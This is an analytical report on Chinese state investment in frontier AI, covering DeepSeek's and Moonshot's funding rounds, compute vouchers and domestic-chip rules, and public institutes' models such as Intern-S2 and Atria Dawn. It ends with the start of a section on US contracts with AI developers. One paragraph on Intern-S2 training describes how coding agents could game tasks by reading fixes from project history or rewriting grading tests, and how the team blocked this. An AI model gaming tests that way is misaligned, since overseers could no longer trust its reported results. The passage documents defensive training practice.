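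Benzinga, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that the AI fund would invest across the whole supply chain, from computing and data to algorithms and applications, and was particularly interested in robots. Wei Wei, an industry ministry official, said in October 2026 that the fund had backed a batch of good projects, but Zhantou Guancha's *AI Investments by Three National Funds* (2026) points out that Wei named no companies and gave no sums. Caixin's *60 Billion Yuan National AI Fund Has Backed a Batch of Projects* (2026) links to an English version whose headline describes the fund as backing model developers. The main evidence of which companies the fund has backed comes from company registries and press reports.

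### The trillion-yuan venture fund

In March 2025 the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced a national venture capital guidance fund that would last 20 years and attract nearly 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors. When the fund started work in December 2025, the central government contributed 100 billion yuan, raised by selling special treasury bonds. Many reports had described the fund as a trillion-yuan state fund for AI and other technology.

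That money supports three regional funds, around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao area, which planned to raise at least 50 billion yuan each. Together they would have about 150 billion yuan, 15% of the headline figure. The rest depends on sub-funds that have yet to find investors.

| Fund | Committed | Hoped for | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan, payable over several years | Matching investment from companies and other funds | Chips and chipmaking equipment |
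| National AI Fund | 60.06 billion yuan, nearly all of it from the Big Fund | Matching investment from companies and other funds | Computing, data, algorithms, applications |
| National venture capital guidance fund | 100 billion yuan of central money | Nearly 1 trillion yuan in total | Small, young technology companies |

The venture fund could hardly back a frontier AI developer, because it is meant for companies worth less than 500 million yuan and limits each investment to 50 million yuan. DeepSeek was worth about 700 times that valuation limit when it first took outside money. The fund may help a company that takes DeepSeek's place in ten years, which is roughly what its designers intended.

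### Vouchers, cheap power and domestic chips

Local governments also help companies pay for computing, often through vouchers. A company rents AI chips from a data center, and the city covers part of the bill. The government gets no shares and has no say in what the company builds.

Shenzhen's program, from December 2024, provides up to 500 million yuan a year for "training vouchers". They cover up to 50% of a contract to rent computing for training large models, or 60% for a start-up, with a maximum of 10 million yuan. Suppose a start-up rents 64 chips for 90 days at 10 yuan per card-hour:

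64 chips × 24 hours × 90 days × 10 yuan ≈ 1.38 million yuan

The voucher could cover about 830,000 yuan, leaving the company to pay 550,000. Without it, a small team might not train a model.

The same terms would cover a much smaller share of a large developer's costs. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million to rent, or about 40 million yuan. Half of that is 20 million yuan, but the maximum voucher is 10 million, a quarter of the bill. V3 was also known for being cheap to train, and the estimate excluded earlier experiments. Shenzhen's annual voucher budget would pay for 50 vouchers of the maximum size.

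A voucher also subsidizes the data center's operator, who can charge more if they know the city will pay half. Vouchers work best where machines would otherwise be idle. If the chips are already fully booked, the subsidy mostly raises the price.

The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had begun cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Centers with Nvidia chips did not qualify. Chinese chips needed 30–50% more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, so at half price their owners would pay 65–75% of what an Nvidia center paid for power. The subsidy did not offset the cost of rewriting software for the Chinese chips.

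Stricter central government guidance, which became known in November 2025, required new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The government did not publish the text, so its exact scope is uncertain.

The rule gives Huawei and smaller Chinese chip designers a guaranteed market, and the revenue should help them improve. But it also puts China's model developers at some disadvantage, at least for the next few years. A state-funded center may have chips that leading developers do not want, and private companies may still prefer to pay very high prices for Nvidia's.

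### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek relied on its parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, for funding until 2026. The Big Fund did not lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round, although reports in the spring had suggested it would. Jiang (2026) reported in June, in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, that the founder, Liang, was the largest investor, with about 20 billion yuan of his own money.

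The round raised about 51 billion yuan, so Liang supplied roughly two-fifths. Tencent contributed about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. The National AI Fund paid only about 980 million, or 2%, according to Zheng (2026), in *DeepSeek's Second Round Closes: Who Are the 31 Investors?*

Eastmoney's *DeepSeek's First Funding Round Closes* (2026) reported in July that the AI fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to the company registry. At the reported price of 980 million yuan, that stake implies a value of about 350 billion yuan for the whole company. Press estimates ranged from about 330 billion to 400 billion yuan, so the reported price and the registered stake are consistent.

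The state fund's terms were more unusual than the size of its investment. The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reports that investors had to put their money into a partnership managed by Liang. They had no votes and could not sell for five years unless DeepSeek listed earlier. Fortune (2026), citing The Information, reports that the AI fund was exempt and bought its shares directly, with voting rights and no lock-up.

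A 0.28% vote cannot block any of DeepSeek's decisions, so it is weak evidence that the state demanded a say in them. Yang (2026), in *DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Financing Closes*, reports that another state investor stayed out of the second round because its rules did not let it enter this kind of structure. The AI fund may have had similar rules, which could explain the vote.

A small stake can carry special rights. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. Nobody has reported a similar arrangement at DeepSeek, but its shareholder agreement is not public.

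### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again in mid-July, with a target of 50 billion yuan. By October it had raised about 105.5 billion yuan and was worth about 615.5 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) calls this the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts.

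| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Largest investors | Liang, 20 billion; Tencent, 10 billion | Tencent and CATL's group, 10 billion each |
| National AI Fund | About 0.98 billion | About 1 billion |
| Share from all state investors | 2% | 27% |
| Company's value afterward | 330–400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |

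The 27% comes from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, which the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi summarized. Readers can check the figure against registry filings, which list 31 new partners in the holding partnership for the second round and each partner's share. Tencent's reported 10 billion yuan bought 9.5653%, so the whole partnership should have received about 104.5 billion yuan. The table below estimates the other partners' investments by applying their shares to that total.

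| State investor | Share of the partnership | Approximate payment |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 8.0 billion yuan |
| CITIC Securities | 7.65% | 8.0 billion yuan |
| Fund linked to China Life | 4.78% | 5.0 billion yuan |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 3.0 billion yuan |
| Two entities linked to CICC, an investment bank | 1.91% | 2.0 billion yuan |
| Fund linked to SMIC, the chipmaker | 1.60% | 1.7 billion yuan |
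| National AI Fund | None | About 1.0 billion yuan |

These add up to 28.7 billion yuan, or 27% of the round.

The AI fund probably bought its shares directly again in the second round, which would explain why it is missing from the list of partners. The partnership's 104.5 billion yuan is 1 billion short of the reported total, and The Information says the fund paid 1 billion. DeepSeek's registered capital also rose by slightly more than the partnership's stake explains. The difference equals 0.16% of the company, worth about 1 billion yuan at the new valuation. If the fund bought that stake, it now owns about 0.4% of DeepSeek.

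Together, the state investors would own about 5% of DeepSeek. This is enough to count as direct sponsorship if the company's models are near the frontier. But these investors probably had different reasons for investing. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services and want good models to run on them. CITIC Securities is reportedly preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing, and might have invested for the same reasons as a private bank. Only the AI fund has a stated mission to develop the industry, and it supplied about 1% of the money in the second round.

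None of the 31 partners can vote. Liang controls the partnership through its general partner, a company that holds only 0.0001% of the partnership's capital. He owns 99% of that company (Liu Xiaojie, 2026, *Has DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Financing Closed?*). Yang's sources say DeepSeek vetted the backers of the funds that wanted to invest, gave out little information, and refused almost every request to change the terms. The investors, including the state ones, seem to have needed DeepSeek more than it needed any one of them.

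DeepSeek needed the money, largely for chips. During the four months of fundraising, the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most other countries. At 19 million yuan each, the entire second round, the largest venture round in Chinese AI, would buy about 5,550 servers with 44,400 chips. Their combined peak performance would be around 110 exaflops at 16 bits, about half that of Colossus in March 2025.

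Cheap electricity cannot make up for this. A B300 and its share of the server and cooling might use 17,500 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about 7,000 yuan at a subsidized rate of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, while the chip's share of the server price is 2.4 million yuan. It is also unclear whether the domestic-chip rule would apply to a data center that DeepSeek built partly with its state investors' money. If it did, taking more state money could make it harder for the company to use the hardware it wants.

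### Moonshot and American capital

State investors have put money into Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models. Yicai Global (2026) reported on May 7 that Moonshot had raised about $2 billion at a valuation above $20 billion. Meituan's investment arm led the round, and China Mobile and CPE, an investment firm backed by the state-owned CITIC group, took part. Later that month, the Beijing AI Industry Fund, a municipal fund, appeared among Moonshot's shareholders.

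In July, the National AI Fund then became the anchor investor in a $3.5 billion round that valued Moonshot at $35 billion, according to a Forkast article by Park that cites Bloomberg. An anchor investor commits early and encourages others to join. The amount the fund invested is not public, so it could be much larger than the investment in DeepSeek or about the same.

Park concludes that Beijing is building a tier of frontier developers instead of picking one winner, and the two investments are consistent with that. But Park also describes the fund as still negotiating to lead DeepSeek's first round, which had closed six weeks earlier with Liang as the main investor, so the article's account of the government's strategy deserves some caution. By October, Moonshot had closed another round at about $50 billion, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

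Between the first reports of DeepSeek's fundraising and these deals, the government moved to limit competition from foreign capital. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) reported on April 24 that the planning commission and other agencies had told several private technology companies, including Moonshot, to refuse American money in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. The policy was part of the response to Meta's purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. The purchase had raised fears that China would lose technology and talent to American buyers.

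Reuters added that StepFun, another model developer, had received the same guidance. It also corrected its report on ByteDance, saying that regulators had "decided on" restrictions for the company but withdrawing the statement that they had told ByteDance about them. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* notes that no Chinese official confirmed the report. There is therefore good evidence that some companies received instructions, but weaker evidence that a general rule exists.

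The Chinese instruction may have had little practical effect, because the United States had already blocked much of this investment. Since January 2025, it has barred American investors from many investments in Chinese companies that develop models with more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, less than a third of the compute in the Llama example. The instruction would matter more for smaller developers and for money that reaches China through offshore funds.

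Limits on American investment have strengthened the position of domestic investors. A Chinese developer that needs billions of dollars and cannot freely raise it from Americans has to rely on Chinese technology companies, the state, or a stock market listing. Moonshot's May and July funding rounds fit this pattern, though its business was growing quickly and state funds might have wanted to invest anyway. Investment restrictions in both countries have probably done as much to bring the Chinese state into these companies as any plan for state ownership.

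### Do state funds pick well?

The investments in DeepSeek and Moonshot are weak evidence of the funds' ability to find good companies. DeepSeek's promise was already clear in June 2026, when Tencent and CATL were also eager to buy. The National AI Fund's first stake gained about 45% on paper in four months, but so did every other investor's stake in the round, and the fund could afford far more than 980 million yuan. State funds had not invested in the company when it was young and cheap, although it wasn't looking for investors then.

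Local government funds had mixed results from their earlier investments in Zhipu and Baichuan. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong and was worth $95 billion by June 2026, according to Jiang, though its shares later fell sharply when early investors became free to sell. Baichuan lost several founders and narrowed its focus to medical AI. In venture capital, one large success can pay for many failures, so this is a respectable record if the funds held enough of Zhipu.

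The worst failures were in chips. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaker with local government backing and plans to spend 128 billion yuan, collapsed in 2020 without selling a chip. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators detained the head of the Big Fund and several people who had managed its money. These cases suggest that officials judged technical claims poorly, and that giving a few people control of so much money made abuse more likely.

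The best broad evidence is more favorable to government funds. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares Chinese government and private venture funds. The government funds invested across more of the country and chose companies that looked weaker at the time of investment, but those companies then grew faster than the ones private funds chose. Private investors also tended to invest in a company after the government did, particularly when the company's local government had backed it despite weak early results.

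This finding has at least two possible explanations. Local officials may know things about nearby companies that a Shanghai investor does not, so their support is useful information. Or their support may itself cause the growth, because a company with a government shareholder can get contracts, land and loans more easily. In that case, the funds help the companies they back, possibly at the expense of better competitors, without being good at picking them. The study also covers thousands of AI companies, most of which are very different from frontier developers.

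Defenders of the funds argue against judging them by individual picks, because the state can wait longer than private investors and make many bets, including on industries that would lose money for a decade. Their best example is CXMT, a company in Hefei that makes the kind of memory AI chips need. In 2017, when China made almost no memory chips of this kind, the city's investment company agreed to supply four-fifths of the money for an 18 billion yuan project. Few private funds would have waited until July 2026, when CXMT sold shares to the public. A few months later, CXMT invested in DeepSeek's second funding round.

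I find this defense convincing for chips because factories take years to build and export controls make a domestic supplier valuable even if it earns little.

 It is weaker for model developers, which can rise or fall within a year and which private investors were already willing to fund.

Judging the National AI Fund by its whole portfolio also requires knowing what it holds. Its known payments to DeepSeek come to about 2 billion yuan, a thirtieth of its capital, and the industry ministry has not published a list of the fund's other investments. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether the fund is a patient investor with many sound investments or one that discloses only its successes.

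## What do China's public research institutes build?

The Chinese state also pays for institutes that train their own models. Since 2025 these institutes have released some of the world's largest open scientific models. But most of their big models start from one that a private Chinese company had already trained, and they still trail the best private models in general ability.

### Who funds and runs the institutes

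The Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) answers to the central government and has more than 100 institutes covering most fields of science. Cities and provinces founded the laboratories best known for AI much later, from 2017 on, often with a local university. Most of these laboratories are "new R&D institutes", which receive public money but have more freedom than ordinary state institutes to set salaries, hire from industry and work with companies.

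| Institute | Founders | Recent AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Central government, 1949 | ScienceOne models |
| Zhejiang Lab, Hangzhou | Zhejiang province, Zhejiang University and Alibaba, 2017 | GeoGPT for earth science; computing satellites |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing city and the science ministry, 2018 | Emu models for images and video; RoboBrain for robots |
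| Pengcheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Shenzhen and Guangdong province, 2018 | Computing networks; large machines with Huawei chips |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city, 2020 | Intern, Atria Dawn and Sage models |
| Shanghai Academy of AI for Science | Shanghai city and Fudan University, 2023 | Scientific models and agents |

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most active of these institutes in large language models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, was chief scientist of IBM's Watson Group and later led AI research at the retailer JD.com, according to *Profile*, a short article by MERICS, a German think tank on China. The laboratory and the city's science commission also jointly offered grants of 500,000 yuan for one-year projects on general AI, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research* (2025). At 10 yuan per chip-hour, a grant would rent 64 chips for about a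 month, enough for a university experiment but not for a large model.

The laboratory's budget is uncertain. LabIndex's *PJLab*, an anonymous web page that cites no sources, estimates 5–8 billion yuan a year and more than 30,000 AI chips. If that is right, the yearly budget is 5–8% of what DeepSeek raised in its second funding round. About 125 people signed the technical report for one of the laboratory's 2026 models, close to the 100 people Rick Stevens thought each FASST model would need.

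Pengcheng's Cloud Brain II, from 2020, has 4,096 Huawei chips and a peak speed of one exaflop at 16-bit precision. Its successor was planned to reach 16 exaflops, 8% of Colossus's capacity in March 2025. Pengcheng also hosts the monitoring platform for the national computing network. Its best-known language models date from before 2025.

### Most of the models have private ancestors

The table lists the main models of known origin that public institutes in Shanghai and the Academy's Zidong Taichu project have released since 2025. Developers can download the weights of every model listed.

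| Model | Institute | Date | Parameters | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mid-2025 | 241 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Early 2026 | 1 trillion | Intern-S1 |
| Intern-S2-Preview | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mid-2026 | 35 billion and 397 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |
| Atria Dawn Preview | Shanghai AI Laboratory | September 2026 | 744 billion | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 |
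| Zidong Taichu 5.0 | Began at a CAS institute | September 2026 | 9 billion | Alibaba's Qwen3.5 |
| Nex-N2.5-Max | Shanghai Innovation Institute | September 2026 | 1.6 trillion | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| Sage-Interaction | Shanghai AI Laboratory | November 2026 | 9 billion | ModelBest's MiniCPM-o 4.5 |

China Science Daily reported the origins of the three September models. InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*, a model card from the laboratory's language-model team, names Qwen3.5 as the base of the model's smaller version. The larger version has exactly as many parameters as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, so it is almost certainly based on Qwen3.5 too. BAAI's RoboBrain 2.0 and versions of Zhejiang Lab's GeoGPT also build on Alibaba's models.

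This is a change for Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had trained its earlier InternLM models from scratch. In *Intern-S1* (2025), its team explains that continuing from existing open models made better use of its computing and let it concentrate on science. The team trained Qwen3 on another 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific. The resulting model uses only 28 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb:

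6 × (2.8 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ operations

Alibaba had trained the original model, which has 22 billion active parameters, on about 36 trillion tokens. That works out to 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, so the laboratory therefore added about 18% to the computing Alibaba had already done.

Intern-S1-Pro has four times as many parameters as Intern-S1 but probably took no more computing to train. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes how the Shanghai laboratory expanded the earlier model by adding many more "experts", the blocks of parameters that a mixture-of-experts model switches on and off. The new model uses 22 billion parameters per token and trained on 6 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7.9 × 10²³ operations. That is a thousandth of what Solstice could perform in 90 days. Still, the laboratory has built a trillion-parameter model for science, the size that Intel and Argonne once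 planned for AuroraGPT.

Intern-S1's training software included FlashAttention-3 and other components written for Nvidia's H100 generation, so the laboratory almost certainly used Nvidia chips in 2025. For Intern-S2-Preview, the laboratory mentions GPUs but not their maker or number.

### How the laboratory trained Intern-S2-Preview

The technical report *Intern-S2-Preview* (Bai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the 397-billion-parameter model's development in detail, from training on scientific text to final tests.

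The first stage uses scientific papers. Ordinary text extraction often loses a page's layout and the connection between a figure and the paragraph that discusses it, so the team also trains the model on images of whole pages. Software turns each page into a sequence of visual patches and removes the blank ones. The model then picks the next patch from a set of candidates, much as it normally predicts the next token.

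The team finds pages with useful figures by measuring how well a language model predicts the text with and without the figures. For example, the team keeps a page in the training data if a diagram of a chemical mechanism makes the surrounding text easier to predict, and removes a page if an advertisement makes almost no difference.

In the second stage, the model imitates worked solutions. Intern-S1-Pro and other open models generated many of these, and the team checked the results with other models and human specialists.

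The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the same question several times and an automatic checker scores each attempt. An answer's credit is its score minus the average score of the other attempts. If one answer in four is right, the right answer gets 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer gets 0 − ⅓ = −⅓. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every credit is zero and the software substitutes another question. Once the model gets a question right often enough, shorter correct answers get more credit than long ones.

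The team trains a second copy of the model as an agent on software and command-line tasks. It drew on seven public collections with about 215,000 tasks, of which Nvidia supplied 80,000. An agent could pass these tasks without solving them by looking up the fix in a project's history or by rewriting the test that will grade it. To prevent this, the team deletes the history, hides the grading tests, and restores the original test files after the agent stops.

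Finally, the laboratory combines the two copies. A third "student" model writes an answer, and the reasoning or agent copy, depending on the task, acts as its teacher. For every token, the student's credit is:

credit = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the teacher would choose a token 60% of the time and the student 30%, the credit is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the student learns to choose it more often. This gives feedback on every token, while a checker gives only one score for a whole answer.

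The team also built an optional 4-billion-parameter memory for biology. It predicts the next token alongside the main model, and a small router sets the weight of each prediction. Adding the memory raised the average score on a biology test from 56.9 to 60.3 without changing the main model. Another institute could, in principle, add a memory for its own field without retraining the main model's 397 billion parameters.

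### How good is it?

Bai and colleagues compared the model with Qwen3.5-397B, several other Chinese models and three private American ones: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The last column gives the best score among those three.

| Test | Task | Intern-S2-Preview | Qwen3.5-397B | Best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology-Instructions | DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 56.9 | 4.5 | 13.9 |
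| MP20 (internal test) | Crystal structures | 67.9 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| SciReasoner | Questions from several sciences | 64.0 | 45.0 | 61.2 |
| MolecularIQ | Structure of molecules | 61.5 | 41.5 | 76.4 |
| SciCode | Code for research problems | 49.1 | 46.4 | 56.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Long software tasks | 61.6 | 43.6 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 67.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 |

Intern-S1-Pro's most lopsided wins are the weakest evidence of its scientific ability. Its report acknowledges that it was trained on the same underlying dataset as the specialized biology model it beat on Biology-Instructions. Training on the tasks and their answer formats gives a model a large advantage over a general model without that training. MP20 also comes with 27,136 training examples. These results show that training on specialized data works, which is useful to a biologist, but not that the model understands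 biology better than GPT-5.5.

The SciReasoner scores are another reason for caution. In the laboratory's March report, Intern-S1-Pro scored 55.5, while GPT-5.2 scored 13.6 and Gemini 3 Pro 14.7. In August, the next Intern model led GPT-5.5 by less than three points. The March test ran with extended reasoning turned off, which may have held back the American models, since they probably did not become four times as good at science between versions.

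Comparing Intern-S2-Preview with Qwen3.5 is fairer, because the difference is roughly what the laboratory added. Intern-S2-Preview scored 18 points higher on SWE-bench Pro and 16 points higher on Terminal-Bench. These are substantial gains in areas where commercial developers also compete hard, and they show that the laboratory can improve a strong model. But Intern-S2-Preview remained well behind Claude Opus 4.8 on both tests, and Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model by the time the laboratory published its next paper in September.

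### Atria Dawn, a general-purpose model

That September paper, *Atria Dawn* (2026), presents a model for research, software and office work. The laboratory works closely with local universities, and the paper's contact authors have Fudan University addresses. The model had the highest reported score on 5 of 16 tests, including web research and finding security flaws, but the table has no Claude Opus 5 score for three of those five. On the 12 tests with scores for both models, Atria Dawn scored higher on three. On SWE-bench Pro, it scored 59.6 against Claude Opus 5's 74.7.

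The paper compares Atria Dawn with GLM-5.3 but not with GLM-5.2, the model it started from. The laboratory tested GLM-5.2 for the Intern-S2 report, and it scored 62.1 on SWE-bench Pro and 77.9 on Terminal-Bench. Atria Dawn scored 59.6 and 78.3. The test setups may differ, but the extra training seems to have improved coding little.

Of the institutes' releases, Atria Dawn is probably the closest to a state-built frontier model. A city-funded laboratory is responsible for it, and it is more general than anything the American national laboratories are known to be training. However, Zhipu did the expensive initial training, and the result is a step below the best private models. On the scale of state involvement, it therefore counts as state model-building, just short of direct sponsorship of the frontier.

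The laboratory has continued with a series called Sage. NetEase's *Shanghai AI Lab Opens the Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that the newest general agent set records on four agent tests. A smaller model, Sage-Interaction, can listen and speak at the same time while it passes harder requests to an agent in the background. It responds 1.29 seconds after a speaker finishes, according to Yang Liang's *Shanghai AI Lab Opens Sage-Interaction* (2026).

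### ScienceOne

The Chinese Academy of Sciences launched ScienceOne Omni, a scientific foundation model, in July 2025 and an upgraded version a year later. The new version can predict and generate scientific data as well as answer questions. Xinhua's *China launches upgraded ScienceOne Omni scientific foundation model* (2026) reports that the team built 8 million examples of scientific reasoning covering more than 200 tasks.

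Some of the training data comes from conventional simulations, in which a supercomputer calculates how molecules move or how their electrons behave. This gives an organization with its own scientific computers an advantage, because it can produce accurate data that no company could collect from the web. Researchers can use the Academy's platform to adapt the model to their field or build agents on it. They have applied it in mechanics, astronomy and chemistry. Xinhua gives no parameter count or test scores, so ScienceOne is hard to compare with the Intern models.

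Shanghai now funds two institutes with competing scientific models. The second, the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, developed a platform with Fudan University and a local company, INF. The platform offers over 400 scientific models and tools and 22 petabytes of data, according to the Shanghai government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026). Its agent, Dasheng, breaks a research project into steps and coordinates the tools. In July 2026 the academy openly released an 11-billion-parameter scientific model, according to Jiqizhixin's *11B Multimodal Science Foundation Model* (2026).

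### Agents on the national supercomputing internet

The National Supercomputing Internet is probably the closest Chinese counterpart to the American Science Cloud. It sells computing time and hosts software and open models, including Atria Dawn and Intern-S2.

In December 2025 the network introduced an agent for scientific computing. Suppose a chemist asks which of 50 additives would make a battery fluid more stable. The agent breaks the question into calculations, finds computing time for them, and runs the appropriate simulation software. It then analyzes the results and writes a report. The chemist does not need to know how to write a job script for each machine.

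*China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025), published by CASAD, the Academy's body of elected scientists, says the agent handles nearly 100 common kinds of calculation and cuts a day's task to about an hour. The agent probably saves most of that time by preparing jobs and processing their output, since it cannot make a simulation itself run 24 times faster. Qian Depei, a computer scientist and Academy member, emphasized that agents bring together scattered computing power, software and knowledge (China Daily, 2025).

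The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) presented this as a rival to Genesis that gives AI direct access to, and control over, national supercomputing networks. It warned that such access could leak citizens' data or weapons details. "Control" seems too strong, because CASAD describes an agent that schedules jobs and starts programs when a user asks, and a scientist with an account could already do both. The risk of a leak depends mainly on which files the agent can open, and China's weapons designers presumably use separate machines.

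The network's hardware has also grown. In April 2026 the computer maker Sugon announced a cluster of 60,000 AI chips for science at the network's main node in Zhengzhou (Henan government, 2026, *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips*). The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026) reported that the cluster contains no American chips. The network also offered over 3 million conventional processor cores, according to China Daily. The cluster has more than half as many AI chips as are planned for Solstice, but Solstice's should be much faster.

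In July the network opened a six-month program for outside developers to contribute agents, models and tools (Yicai Global, 2026). Some of the tools will use the Model Context Protocol, as Genesis's accelerator team does. The two countries' designs are therefore much the same, though Genesis also aims to connect AI to experimental equipment across the laboratories. China put its agent into service about seven months before the Energy Department demonstrated its platform in Washington.

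### Does any Chinese body play the Energy Department's role?

China has no single equivalent of the US Energy Department, which pays for research, owns most of its laboratories' facilities and decides how scientists share its supercomputers. China's science ministry leads the supercomputing internet, the Chinese Academy of Sciences runs its own institutes and ScienceOne, and cities fund the new laboratories. Two other agencies have their own national computing platforms. The Communist Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, is above all of them, but it sets strategy and does not run laboratories.

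The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 listed science first among six areas for AI. It assigned work to many ministries and local governments but did not create a program like Genesis, which has one director and a list of deadlines.

The Academy of Sciences is the nearest equivalent. It has institutes in many fields, large scientific instruments and a model meant to serve all of them. But it does not control the supercomputing internet and cannot tell Shanghai AI Laboratory what to build. This division of control probably leads to duplicated work, as in Shanghai, but one bad decision or canceled budget would also do less damage than it would to Genesis.

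### Founders, data and software

Some of the institutes' most valuable contributions have been people who founded AI companies. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who led BAAI's Wu Dao project, helped found Zhipu. Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before starting Moonshot. The brothers who founded the chip designer Cambricon came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. The founders also had strong university careers, so these companies might have existed anyway. But BAAI gave some of the founders early experience with very large models when few Chinese organizations could afford to train one.

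Staff have also moved from companies to institutes. Zhou came to Shanghai from industry, and Lin Dahua, who co-founded the AI company SenseTime, co-wrote the Intern-S2 report.

The institutes also build less visible shared data and tools. Shanghai AI Laboratory's MinerU software converts scientific PDFs, including their equations and tables, into text that a model can learn from. For its Intern-S1 model, the laboratory also trained small classifiers to find scientific pages on the web, which raised the share of relevant material in the pages it selected from about 2% to 50%. Any developer can use MinerU, and the laboratory also publishes its software for training and running models.

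BAAI is working on the incompatibility of Chinese chips, which limits the whole national computing network. Its FlagOS software provides common versions of the basic operations in a neural network, so developers can write a program once and run it on chips from several makers. A public institute is a sensible place to do this work, because no single chip company has much reason to pay for software that would help its competitors by making switching easy. BAAI has a further incentive because the United States put it on a trade blacklist in March 2025.

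### Do companies or institutes carry China's frontier?

Recent models suggest that companies, rather than state-backed laboratories, lead advanced AI in China. Around the end of 2024, MERICS had described the laboratories as frontrunners, in contrast to the United States, where large companies led. But Shanghai's largest recent models build on work by Alibaba or Zhipu, and no leading Chinese developer is known to have built its main model on an institute's. Companies are also active in scientific AI. *Bohrium + SciMaster* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a platform for scientific agents. The work was led by DP Technology, a private Beijing company, with co-authors from the Academy.

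A defender of the institutes could reply that they use an open model to save money, not because they can't train their own. Repeating Alibaba's work would waste public money, and the laboratory can spend the savings on scientific data that companies neglect. The large gains over Qwen3.5 support this argument, as does the estimate of 30,000 chips, if it is anywhere near correct. If that many chips matched the H100's speed and ran at 40% of peak, they could complete the training run in the 2024 Llama example in about five weeks, so the laboratory may be able to train a large model from scratch and have chosen not to.

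Training a frontier model on the same 30,000 chips would take about two years, and the laboratory would have to stop almost all its other work. Solstice could finish the same run in 90 days. The present evidence suggests that private firms build China's frontier models, while the institutes adapt those models for science and train some of the firms' staff.

This arrangement depends on companies continuing to release their best weights. Alibaba has usually kept the weights of its strongest "Max" models private. If Alibaba and Zhipu stopped releasing large models, Shanghai AI Laboratory would have to work from older ones, negotiate for access, or ask the government for a far larger computer.

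## Does the US government fund, own or direct frontier AI companies?

The US government buys services from frontier AI developers, but there is no public evidence that it owns shares in any of them. Its payments are tiny compared with private investment. The government has far more influence over when developers release their models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models for 19 days. Two weeks after that order, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request.

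### Defense contracts

In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies earn money only for work the department orders. When it signed OpenAI's contract in June, the department committed just under $2 million, about 1% of the maximum.

The four contracts look like purchases with some paid development, although their full terms are not public. The public descriptions mostly concern agents and other tools that run on the companies' existing models. None of them includes training a new general-purpose model, even though the department described OpenAI's task as developing "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for combat and office work.

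The contract money gave the department little leverage over Anthropic. In February 2026 they fell out over the terms for using Claude on classified systems. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department cut ties and declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that can stop defense contractors from using its products in their military work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the label legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court in June. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

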